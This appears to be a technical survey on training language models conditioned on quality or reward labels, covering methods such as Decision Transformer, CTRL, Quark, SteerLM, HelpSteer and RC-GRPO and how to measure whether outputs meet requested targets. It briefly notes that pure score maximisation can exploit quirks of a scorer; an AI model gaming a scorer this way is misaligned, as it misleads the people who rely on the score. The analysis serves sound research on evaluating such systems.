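# Conditioning language models on declared targets and checking that outputs meet them

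## What it means to condition a language model on a target

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by drawing tokens one at a time. Conditioning the model on a target means training it on labeled text and then putting the desired label in the prompt. In the simplest case, a company has a large file of customer questions and replies, and reviewers have marked each reply "good" or "bad". The company puts the mark before each reply and trains the model on the whole file, including the bad replies. It then adds "good" after each new question, and the model writes the reply.

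*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes a version in which an automatic score replaces the reviewers. Sentences or lines that score at or above a threshold get a special "good" token in front, and the rest get a "bad" one. Generation then starts from the "good" token.

The declared target is the level of quality or safety that the company says its replies should have. The label is the word "good", which stands for that target in training and in the prompt. The scorer is the person, rule, classifier or other model that assigns the labels. The conditioned model is the result of the training.

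### Sampling good replies and maximising a score

A conditioned model samples from p(y | x, c), the probability of output y given prompt x and a label c, such as "good" or "bad". It is trained by ordinary next-token prediction. For each example, the loss is the sum of −log p(yᵢ | x, c, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) over the tokens of the reply, and training adjusts the network to reduce that sum. Nothing in the loss favors "good" over "bad", so a user who puts "bad" in the prompt gets bad replies by the same mechanism.

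Bayes' rule shows where the label acts:

p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) · p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

The probability of a reply given a label is the reply's probability without any label, multiplied by the chance that the scorer gives the reply that label, and rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one.

| Reply | Share of the file | Chance of a "good" mark | Probability under the label "good" | Probability after pure score maximisation |
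|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vague | 60% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| B, correct but incomplete | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C, correct and complete | 10% | 90% | 30% | 100% |

With "good" in the prompt, the model still gives the vague reply one time in five, because that reply made up a fifth of the replies that reviewers marked "good". The model reproduces the distribution of replies marked "good", including the reviewers' mistakes, and gives common replies more often than rare ones. A model trained to maximise the score gives C every time. That is better as long as the 90% reflects merit and not a quirk of the scorer that training has exploited.

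In practice, engineers seldom maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that the best solution to the penalised problem multiplies each output's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty weight, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an output is marked "good" and the penalty weight is one, this formula gives the 20, 50 and 30% in the table. Halving the penalty weight raises C to 50% and lowers A to below 4%. In theory, then, conditioning and reward maximisation differ only in the penalty weight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) restates the result as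 updating the original model on the reward, and adds that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training early.

### Rewards as inputs

The practice of giving a model the desired reward as an input comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Reinforcement learning methods usually predict the reward each action will bring and favour the actions with the highest predictions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the desired reward an input instead. The agent receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action.

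The training examples are records of past behavior, labeled afterward with the results achieved. If an agent took twenty random steps and collected 7 points, those steps are a valid demonstration of how to collect 7 points in twenty steps. Every pair of start and end times in a record gives another example, so a record of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, expressed conditioning on a target as the conditional probability of an action given the current state, a desired return and a number of steps. The return is the total reward of a sequence of actions. For a language model, the state corresponds to the prompt, the desired return to the label, and the action to the output. Their smallest example has four states. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points and leads to a state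 where the only further move loses 1 point; another action earns 1 point and ends the episode. An agent asked for 2 points in one step therefore takes the first action, an agent asked for 1 point in one step takes the second, and an agent asked for 1 point in two steps takes the first again.

They also requested a range of returns from an agent trained for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and averaged the results over 100 episodes for each request. Requested and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98, although most of the later training had used episodes with returns near the maximum. Some other agents failed to produce very low returns on request. Correlation is a lenient test here, since an agent that delivered exactly half of every request would still have a correlation of 1.

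Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, brought the idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They turned each recorded episode into a sequence of triples, each made up of a return-to-go, a state and an action. The return-to-go at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

The network learns to predict each action from the preceding triples and the current return-to-go and state. To use it, an operator supplies a starting state and a desired return. At each step, the model outputs an action and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The program then subtracts the reward from the remaining return and feeds the updated return and new state back into the model.

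Their introductory example is finding the shortest path through a network of nodes. The reward is −1 at every node except the goal, where it is 0, so a return of −3 means reaching the goal in three moves. An agent three moves away starts with a request for −3. After one move it has received −1, so the remaining request is −3 − (−1) = −2. After the second move the request is −1, and at the goal it is 0. If the first move was a wrong turn, however, the remaining request is still −2, even though that return may be impossible from the new node.

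People who want the shortest path usually do not know its length, and in the graph experiment Chen and colleagues did not supply it. They had the model predict the return-to-go as well as the action, and multiplied the predicted probability of each path length by a weight that favors short paths. The weight for a path of k moves is (11 − k)^10, so a path of two moves gets about 59,000 times the weight of a path of eight. A length to which the model gives almost no probability still stays improbable after the multiplication.

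The training data were 1,000 random walks of ten steps each on a graph of 20 nodes. The model generated paths close to the shortest possible length, and 15.8% of them appeared in no training walk, because the model had joined pieces of different walks. Conditioning can therefore do somewhat more than retrieve the best recorded example. However, the graph is tiny and the outcome of every move is certain, which is the easiest setting for achieving a requested return.

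Chen and colleagues compared their Decision Transformer, which trains on poor episodes as well as good ones, with imitating only the best episodes. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, the two did about equally well. Imitating the top 10% scored 56.7 on average, and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. On the Atari game Breakout, with only 1% of a large archive of play, the filtered method scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer 267.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Poor episodes still carry information about how the game works, and that information matters when data is scarce. The transformer itself may matter less. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Emmons and colleagues matched its results on most of the robot tasks in 2022 using a small, simple network.

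In a game, the method subtracts each reward from the target as it is earned. This step does not carry over to text, because a scorer usually rates a reply only once, after it is finished. The label therefore stays the same from the first token to the last.

### Control codes

Researchers had used the same construction for text generation without framing it in terms of rewards. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, with a control code in front of each passage. The codes were based on the source of the text, such as "Wikipedia", "Books", "Reviews", the name of a discussion forum or the web address of a news article. The loss is the one given above, with the control code as c.

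For product reviews, the code could include a rating. "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product that leaves curls "defined without making them crunchy", and "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Both reviews were competently written. The number had recorded what a customer thought of the product, so it controlled how favorable the review was, not how well it was written.

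The date in a web address likewise leads the model to write text typical of the period, whether or not it is true. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Obama and Cameron when the date was 2014 and about Trump and May when it was 2018. For September 2007, it wrote about Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office that June. Keskar and colleagues say explicitly that the model learns correlations between codes and text, not whether the text is true or right.

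Even without an explicit label, an ordinary language model picks up on the kind of text it is continuing. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) explains what a label adds, using the example of a training set that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model's prediction is an average of what would come next on Wikipedia and what would come next on Reddit, weighted by how probable each source is given the words so far. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt shift those weights, so whoever writes the prompt controls them. When a label gives the source, the model predicts what would come next in that source, and the prediction no longer depends on the weights.

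A trained network can fall short of this ideal if the label has little effect on its output. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they only attached the command to the other inputs, and changed the network's design to strengthen the command's effect. Castillo and colleagues splice unrelated passages together in their training data so that prediction depends less on the preceding text and more on the label.

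### Where scores come from, and what else one can do with them

CTRL's labels came with the data, but labels for quality or safety need a scorer. Two kinds of automatic scorer are common. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a reward model as one that uses human choices between pairs of replies to assign a score r(x, y) to a single reply y to a prompt x. A higher score means that the same raters would be more likely to prefer the reply. A reward model is usually a language model trained further to produce these scores. In the model-as-judge method, a language model scores outputs in place of human annotators. This is cheap, but *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that nobody should assume such a judge is reliable.

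*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows conditioning on a target in current use at the chip company Nvidia. A judge model rates each training document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and efficiency, then uses these ratings to give an overall score from 1 to 5. The score is converted into a label from "low" to "high" and placed in front of the document. At generation time, the prompt includes the label for the desired quality. Reward-conditioned reinforcement learning inspired the method, and Cui and colleagues cite the Decision Transformer as broadly related work.

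Conditioning is an alternative to three other uses of a score, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, with the same next-token loss. If the examples are only the good replies, the ideal result is again p(y | x, good), but the model can't then be asked for any other quality level. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning has the model generate replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to raise the expected score. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by saying that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce prepared answers, while reinforcement learning gives it feedback on its own answers.

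Best-of-N sampling draws N replies from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. With the replies in the table above and N = 4, it returns C about 34% of the time and A about 13%, and generation takes four times as much compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that extra samples help only if the reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

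### Three questions about one reply

Suppose a model takes quality labels from 1 to 10, and an operator requests a 9. The scorer that labelled the training data rates the reply 7, and experts using the same scale rate it 5. The reply is also twice as long as it should be.

The tracking error is the difference between the requested score and the score the output receives. An output that scores 7 when 9 was requested has a tracking error of two points. Anyone with access to the scorer can compute it without human judgement.

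The proxy error is the difference between the label an output receives and its true score on the declared target. Here the experts' rating estimates the true score, so the proxy error is another two points (7 against 5). Better training on the same labels can remove the tracking error without fixing the proxy error. The scorer would then give the reply a 9, and the experts might still give it a 5. The two errors can also cancel out. If the scorer had rated the reply 7 and the experts 9, the customer would have received what the operator asked for, even though the model missed its label and the scorer was wrong.

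The extra length is a side effect, a change in a property that the request did not mention. It may also explain part of the proxy error, if the scorer gives longer replies more credit and the experts do not. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists a preference for longer answers, whatever their quality, among the known biases of judge models. Newer evidence makes this bias a weaker default explanation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found it to be small, below 0.011, in every judge it tested, including frontier models released up to April 2026, though it used only one set of instructions for comparing pairs. Two judges in commercial use, however, gave highly repeatable verdicts that depended markedly on the order of the answers. Before blaming the length, the operator in the example would need to have the reply shortened to its proper length and score it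 again.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) separate two of these three quantities in a similar way in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They treat a rewriting request as a movement in a space whose axes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Error along the requested direction is miscalibration, which corresponds to tracking error, and movement at right angles to it is a side effect. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to make texts harder to read and did not mention formality, the texts also became more formal. They measured every axis with a fixed formula, such as a school-grade index of reading difficulty, so that scoring errors could not be mistaken for model errors. No such formula exists for the quality of a reply, so an operator who declares a target quality of 9 needs the experts as well as the scorer.

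## Fine-tuning on outputs labelled with scores

Most systems that condition a language model on a score follow the same procedure:

1. Collect replies to a set of prompts. The model can write them, or they can come from an existing dataset.
2. Have a scorer rate every reply.
3. Turn each score into a label, such as a special token, a number written out as text or a sentence of feedback.
4. Train the model on all the replies, good and bad, with each reply's label beside its prompt and the ordinary next-token loss.
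5. Put the desired label in the prompt and generate.

Developers often repeat the first four steps, putting a high label in the prompt to get better replies for the next round. A reply may still score badly despite the high label, so they have to decide whether to train on it with the label they requested or the label that matches its score.

### Quark: sorting outputs by rank

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-2 write less toxic text. They scored its outputs with Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is, and set the scale so that 0 meant toxic and 1 meant harmless.

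The original model first writes a continuation for every training prompt. A program scores the continuations, pools them, sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal groups, or quantiles, each with its own token. After a period of training, the model writes new continuations with the token for the highest-scoring quantile in the prompt. The program adds these to the pool and sorts the whole pool again, and training resumes.

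Suppose the pool holds ten replies and there are five quantiles, the number Lu and colleagues used for toxicity. Each quantile gets two replies. The model then writes ten more under the top token, r5, and they score between 0.62 and 0.97. All twenty go through the sorting together:

| Token | Scores in round one | Scores in round two |
|---|---|---|
| r5 (best) | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 |
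| r4 | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 |
| r3 | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.79, 0.81 |
| r2 | 0.31, 0.44 | 0.52, 0.58, 0.62, 0.67 |
| r1 (worst) | 0.12, 0.25 | 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44 |

The model is trained on each reply with the label that matches the reply's score. The new reply that scored 0.62 was generated from a request for r5, but it is labelled r2 in training.

For a reply y from quantile k, the loss is

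−log p_θ(y | x, r_k) + β · Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎, r_k) )

where p₀ is the original model and p_θ the one in training. The first term is ordinary conditional training. The second compares the two models' predictions at every token and grows when the new model gives little probability to words that the original considered likely. The weight β was 0.05. When Lu and colleagues raised it, the text became more fluent and slightly more toxic.

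The test used 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, compared with 3.5% for the Quark model and 4.4% for a model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Quark also reduced fluency less than PPO did. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO. On story-writing prompts, a kind absent from training, Quark cut the share with at least one toxic continuation from 61% to 1.8%.

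Perspective both assigned the training labels and scored the test outputs, so those figures measure only tracking error. The evidence on proxy error comes from human comparisons. Raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. On prompts like those in training, they found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of pairs and more toxic in another 12%. On the story prompts, the figures were 15% and 8%. The human ratings therefore support Quark's improvement over GPT-2, but its lead over PPO is less certain than the Perspective scores suggest.

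The effect of a token can also vary widely with the prompt. In a second experiment, the labels stood for positive or negative sentiment, and the top token produced positive continuations 95% of the time after neutral prompts but only 46.6% of the time after negative ones.

Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured how often validation prompts led to toxic continuations. The full method produced them for 3.5% of prompts. The rate was 18.3% when new samples came from the original model and 10.9% when the sampling prompts carried random tokens. Much of the benefit therefore comes from repeatedly using the top token to find better text. Training on the top quantile alone cut toxicity to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Including lower-scoring examples seems to keep the model from overfitting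 to a narrow set of safe sentences.

### Relative and absolute labels

A quantile label gives a reply's rank within the pool, so the top label doesn't correspond to a fixed level of quality. Even in a pool of ten terrible replies, the best two would get the top label. In the table, the same reply, which scored 0.83, has the top label in round one and the second-best label in round two. In the toxicity experiment, outputs under every token, even the worst, became less toxic as training went on, while the tokens' ranking by toxicity stayed the same.

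The sorting also pools outputs from different prompts, so an output's label partly reflects how difficult its prompt was. Outputs for a prompt that tends to provoke insults will fall mostly in the lower quantiles, and outputs for a recipe request mostly in the upper ones.

The token r5 alone is not enough for an operator whose declared target is "a score of at least 0.9". At a minimum, the operator also has to save the scores at which the final pool was cut into quantiles. In the example, r5 fits the target in the second round, where the top quantile starts at 0.91, but not in the first, where it starts at 0.83.

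Absolute labels avoid this problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had people rate 37,120 replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters judged each reply on its own, against written criteria for every level, so a 4 for helpfulness means the same thing whatever else is in the dataset, if raters apply the criteria consistently.

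Raters often disagree about scores. For *HelpSteer2*, the successor to the HelpSteer dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 after they clarified the guidelines, used at least three raters per reply and discarded about half of all the ratings. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43. Although the scores were meant to be absolute, raters scored two replies to the same prompt one after the other, because comparing them made the scores better calibrated.

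*HelpSteer2* explains a related weakness of reward models trained on pairs of replies. Such a model learns only which of two replies to the same prompt is better. Adding 3 to every score for one prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged, so the training data fit the shifted scores as well as the original ones. A reply that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a reply that scores 2 on another. If those scores are used as labels, requesting a 4 doesn't specify the same quality for every prompt.

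### A reward score in the prompt

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the Decision Transformer's idea to a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to score about 100,000 replies, a third from their own fine-tuned model and the rest from existing datasets. They rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrote each score as a number just before the reply. They did not repeat the sampling.

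They compared this with three other uses of the same reward model. Filtering trains only on replies with above-average scores. Reward-weighted regression trains on all replies but multiplies each one's loss by exp(R/β), where R is the score, so that better replies count for more. The third was PPO, which Lu and colleagues had also used for comparison. The baseline was the fine-tuned model that all the methods started from.

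| Method | Average GPT-4 rating, out of 10 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 52.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 89 |
| Score in the prompt | 7.06 | 90 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human raters also ranked the score-conditioned model first and PPO second on 100 prompts. The two performed almost equally well, and each won one of the two question sets in the GPT-4 test. The saving in computing time is the clearer result, although Hu and colleagues say that their PPO system was not fully optimized.

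The experiment was a weaker test of the other two methods. With β at 5 and most scores between −2.5 and 2.5, the best replies had only about 2.7 times the weight of the worst. Reward-weighted regression was therefore close to plain imitation of a mixed-quality dataset. Hu and colleagues accept that both methods may need more tuning.

The human raters judged answers on richness, clarity and friendliness, and deliberately not on truthfulness. In one printed example, the question was how many text messages are sent worldwide each minute. The score-conditioned model's answer was 200 million, a figure it attributed to a report. The PPO-trained model's answer was 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 preferred the first answer for its detail.

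For the tests, Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0, about twice as high as the scores of most of the training data, because it worked better than lower values. They also show how the requested score changes the reply to a question about time management. At 5.0 the model gives a list of advice, at 0.0 it asks what the user needs to do, and at −5.0 it writes an instruction to compute a differential equation in Python. The low score seems to have meant a reply that doesn't belong to the question, which a reward model would reasonably score low, rather than poor advice on time management.

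### Several attributes at once

A single score doesn't show what makes a reply good or bad. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead puts seven scores in the prompt, for quality, helpfulness, humor, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. Each runs from 0 to 9, as in the label "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

They first trained a scorer, which they call an attribute prediction model, on human ratings from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They used the scorer to relabel those conversations and to label 348,600 others that had no such ratings. They then trained a language model on the labelled replies. Finally, they had that model write new replies with quality set to 9, rated the replies with the scorer, and trained the model on them with those ratings as labels.

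The best evidence that the labels help is a comparison that kept the training replies the same. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and the model trained without labels earned 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score. Adding the human ratings to the training data raised this to 96.2%. Replacing those ratings with the scorer's predictions helped again, presumably because a single scorer is more consistent than thousands of volunteers. The final round of self-generated replies added just half a point, bringing the complete system to 104.2%. Its answers were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. Human raters also preferred the system to ChatGPT, but by a smaller margin.

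A model can produce better outputs at the top setting without reliably following the other settings. Dong and colleagues took 100 prompts that had previously drawn very inappropriate replies and varied only the requested toxicity. They scored the outputs with Perspective, this time on its usual scale, where 1 is the most toxic.

| Requested toxicity | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
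| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The measured values are in the right order, but moving the request from one end of the scale to the other changed them by 0.04. The labels didn't come from Perspective, so these figures don't give the exact tracking error, but they make it unlikely that a request for 9 produced text the original scorer would rate 9. Humor behaved more like a switch. When asked for a joke with humor set to 6 or below, the model said it didn't know any, but at 9 it told one.

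Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some of the attributes, to keep them from requesting toxic text. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the tokens for the toxic quantiles before releasing a model.

Unlike Quark's loss, SteerLM's has no penalty for moving away from the original model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and had very high perplexity. That version differed from the original SteerLM, which took its replies from existing datasets, so the result points to a risk in the training method more than it shows how Dong and colleagues' model behaves.

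#### Choosing the values to request

With several attributes, an operator has to choose a value for each. Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. The first HelpSteer model used 4, the maximum, for all five of its new attributes, including complexity and verbosity. For HelpSteer2, the developers lowered those two to 2 because the replies in the new dataset were about three times as long and requesting 4 gave worse results. In each case, the developers picked the values that produced the best answers. Verbosity 2, for example, was not a target anyone had declared beforehand.

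Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, derive the requested scores from the user's priorities. They score each reply with two or three reward models, for example for harmlessness and helpfulness, then rescale the scores and write them in the prompt to one decimal place. The user gives each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a formula converts these into the scores to request.

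The obvious formula is linear: a weight of 0 requests the lowest score in the data, a weight of 1 requests the highest, and a weight of 0.5 the midpoint. Someone who cares equally about both objectives would then be asking for mediocre replies on both counts. Yang and colleagues instead maximise the weighted sum of the scores, subject to a limit on how large the scores can be together. The shape of that limit depends on a parameter p. At p = ∞, one high score doesn't restrict the other, and each objective with at least an equal share of the weight gets the maximum request. At p = 2, the two scores compete, like the coordinates of a point on a circle. If scores run from −2 to 2, the formulas give these requests:

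| Weights | Linear | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.8 and −0.8 | 1.7 and −0.4 | 2.0 and 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 2.0 and −2.0 | 2.0 and −2.0 | 2.0 and −2.0 |

Both alternatives beat the linear formula and did about equally well. To derive them, Yang and colleagues assume that a reply's score rises linearly with the score requested, but their measurements show only that the two rise together. The formula helps find good compromises, but a user who requests 2.0 for both objectives should not expect to get 2.0 for both.

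Few replies in the original data scored well on both objectives, so Yang and colleagues added rounds of sampling. They requested the maximum for every score but one and a random value for the last, then removed replies that fell below a threshold on every score. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this method gave better combinations of scores than reinforcement learning with a separate training run for each set of weights on the scores. It took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five such runs. The only scorers in this comparison were the reward models that had supplied the labels.

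### SteerLM 2.0: training the model to follow the request

*HelpSteer2* identifies a gap in SteerLM's training. The loss raises the probability of each recorded reply given its label, but it doesn't penalize the model for generating replies that miss a requested label. This loss would be enough if the data contained prompts, labels and replies in the right proportions, but real datasets don't. Difficult prompts may have few replies with top scores, while an operator will request top scores on every prompt.

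SteerLM 2.0 starts from the ideal distribution, using the same application of Bayes' rule as for the "good" and "bad" labels:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

Here a is the requested set of attribute values. P(y | x) comes from a model fine-tuned without labels, and P(a | x, y) comes from the reward model. The reward model outputs a single number for each attribute, such as 3.0 for helpfulness, so the developers use a bell-like curve called a Beta distribution to convert it into probabilities over the possible ratings. A prediction of 3.0 gets a standard deviation of about a third of a point, which they chose to match the ratings in the training data.

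Training then minimises the KL divergence between this ideal distribution and the conditioned model, Q. For each prompt, the original SteerLM model Q′ writes ten replies to the requested values. Each reply gets a weight

wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

which is high if the reply fits the request and the unlabelled model finds it plausible. Dividing by Q′ corrects for the fact that Q′ produces some replies more often than others. The program rescales the ten weights to add up to 1. It does the same with the ratios Q(yᵢ | a, x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x), which show how much probability the current model gives each reply. Training raises a reply's probability if its first number is larger than its second, and lowers it otherwise.

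Suppose there are four replies instead of ten, with rescaled weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At the start Q equals Q′, so the second number is 0.25 for every reply. The differences are +0.25, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.20, so the model becomes more likely to write the first two replies and less likely to write the others. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies would have made all four more likely.

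The method needs more models than the original. According to NVIDIA's documentation, developers have to supply the unlabelled model and the original SteerLM model before they can train the new one, and the calculation also uses the reward model.

The average score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions marked by GPT-4, rose from 8.17 to 8.28 after two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PPO with the same reward model scored 8.13. On the three other quality benchmarks, SteerLM 2.0 matched the original or did slightly worse. The developers had also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so the gain of 0.11 is hard to interpret.

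None of these benchmarks tests whether the replies have the requested attributes. The developers did not report, for instance, how often a request for verbosity 2 produced a reply that the reward model rated 2. They also trained with only one set of values: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The loss is a sound answer to the problem they identified, but its effect on how closely the model follows requests, especially requests for other values, remains untested.

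### RC-GRPO: high and low tokens in reinforcement learning

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labels to keep reinforcement learning from stalling. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. If one of five attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

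A model fine-tuned on perfect demonstrations tends to repeat itself, so all the attempts in a group often have the same result. Zhong and colleagues therefore fine-tune on 800 successful and 800 failed attempts, holding out a tenth for testing. Each attempt is labelled with a high-reward token if it succeeded or a low-reward token if it failed. During reinforcement learning, each attempt in a group of five gets one of the two tokens at random, with equal probability. If the tokens lead to different success rates, most groups will contain both successes and failures.

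The tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to complete multi-step jobs by calling software tools, such as moving a file and then searching it. An attempt succeeds only if it includes all the necessary calls and leaves the system in the correct final state. At test time, the prompt contains the high-reward token. The test set has 80 tasks, so each task is worth 1.25 percentage points. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, were:

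| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | GRPO | 39 of 80 | 48.75% |
| Successes only | GRPO with tokens | 37 of 80 | 46.25% |
| Successes and failures, labelled | GRPO | 59 of 80 | 73.75% |
| Successes and failures, labelled | GRPO with tokens | 68 of 80 | 85.00% |

Labelled fine-tuning accounts for 20 of the 29 additional tasks. That gap is too large to explain by chance in the choice of tasks, but the labelled version also had more training. It trained for five passes over 1,440 examples (about 450 updates), while the other version trained for two passes over 720 (about 90 updates).

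The tokens in the second stage account for the other nine tasks. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for that gain of about −1 to +24 points. The listed batch sizes also differ, at 256 for the version with tokens and 64 for ordinary GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same step raised the total from 37 tasks to 39.

Some test tasks may also have had close relatives in the training data. The benchmark has four categories of 200 tasks, and tasks with the same number in different categories are related. Zhong and colleagues say that they kept all tasks with the same number on the same side of the split. If the categories share one numbering, each should then have supplied equally many test tasks, but they supplied 18, 23, 17 and 22. Any such overlap would affect all four rows of the table, though not necessarily equally.

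#### What happens to the low token

After the fine-tuning stage of RC-GRPO, the low-reward token means "fail at this task". The reward in the second stage ignores the token, so an attempt that succeeds under the low-reward token gets the same positive advantage as one that succeeds under the high-reward token, and the model learns to succeed under both. The low-reward token gradually loses its meaning because RC-GRPO leaves the successful attempt under the requested label, whereas Quark would move it to a higher one.

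The KL penalty in the loss counteracts this. It keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version given the same token, and that version mostly fails when given the low token. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the penalty and the length of training.

The method's justification depends on the gap in success rate between the high and low tokens. Zhong and colleagues prove that the expected variance of rewards within a group is at least (G − 1)/G · p(1 − p) · ε², where G is the group size, p is the share of high tokens and ε is the difference in success rate between the two tokens. With five attempts and equal shares, this bound is 0.2 · ε². If the success rate is 10% with the low token and 70% with the high token, the bound is 0.072. If training raises the low token's rate to 60%, the bound falls to 0.002. The proof covers the model at the start of reinforcement learning, when ε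 is largest.

Zhong and colleagues do not report success rates under the low token at any stage. They report the gap between the largest and smallest advantage in a group, averaged over the last 70 training steps, which was 3.58 with tokens and 3.46 without. Neither number compares results under the two tokens. Both also exceed 2.5, the widest gap the definition allows in a group of five pass-or-fail attempts (as in the example with one success), so they must come from some other calculation.

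This matters to anyone who wants the label to remain a control, for example to generate realistic failures for testing a monitoring system, but not to someone who will only use the high token and cares about the number of tasks solved. Running the finished model on the same 80 tasks with the low token in the prompt would show whether it can still produce such failures.

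## Conditioning on written feedback, preferences and safety rules

A label can also be a sentence or a page of rules. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of comments on two answers, one redundant but correct and the other compact but full of typos. A scorer might give both 0.8, and a model trained on that number gets no information about how they differ. With the comments as labels, an operator can ask for an answer that is both compact and correct. A written label can also include exceptions, such as allowing blood in a battle scene but not severed limbs.

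Results are harder to check when the target is written feedback than when it is a score. With scores, the tracking error is the difference between two numbers. If the request was "clear and concise" and the output is judged "correct, though verbose", someone has to split the request into parts, judge each part and decide how much each failure matters. A particular wording may also occur only once in the training data, which leaves no group of outputs with that label to compare against.

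### ALT: words in place of tokens

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* introduces ALT, which follows Quark's loop of sampling, scoring, labelling and training but uses ordinary words as labels. The paper reports tests on toxicity reduction, summarization and dialogue.

For toxicity, they repeated Quark's experiment with GPT-2 but labelled the five quantiles in words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". With "nontoxic" in the prompt, 0.4% of the test prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, compared with 1.8% for Quark. Fluency was about the same. The gain may come from GPT-2 having already been trained on text that used the word "toxic" in many contexts, whereas Quark's newly added tokens have no meaning when training starts.

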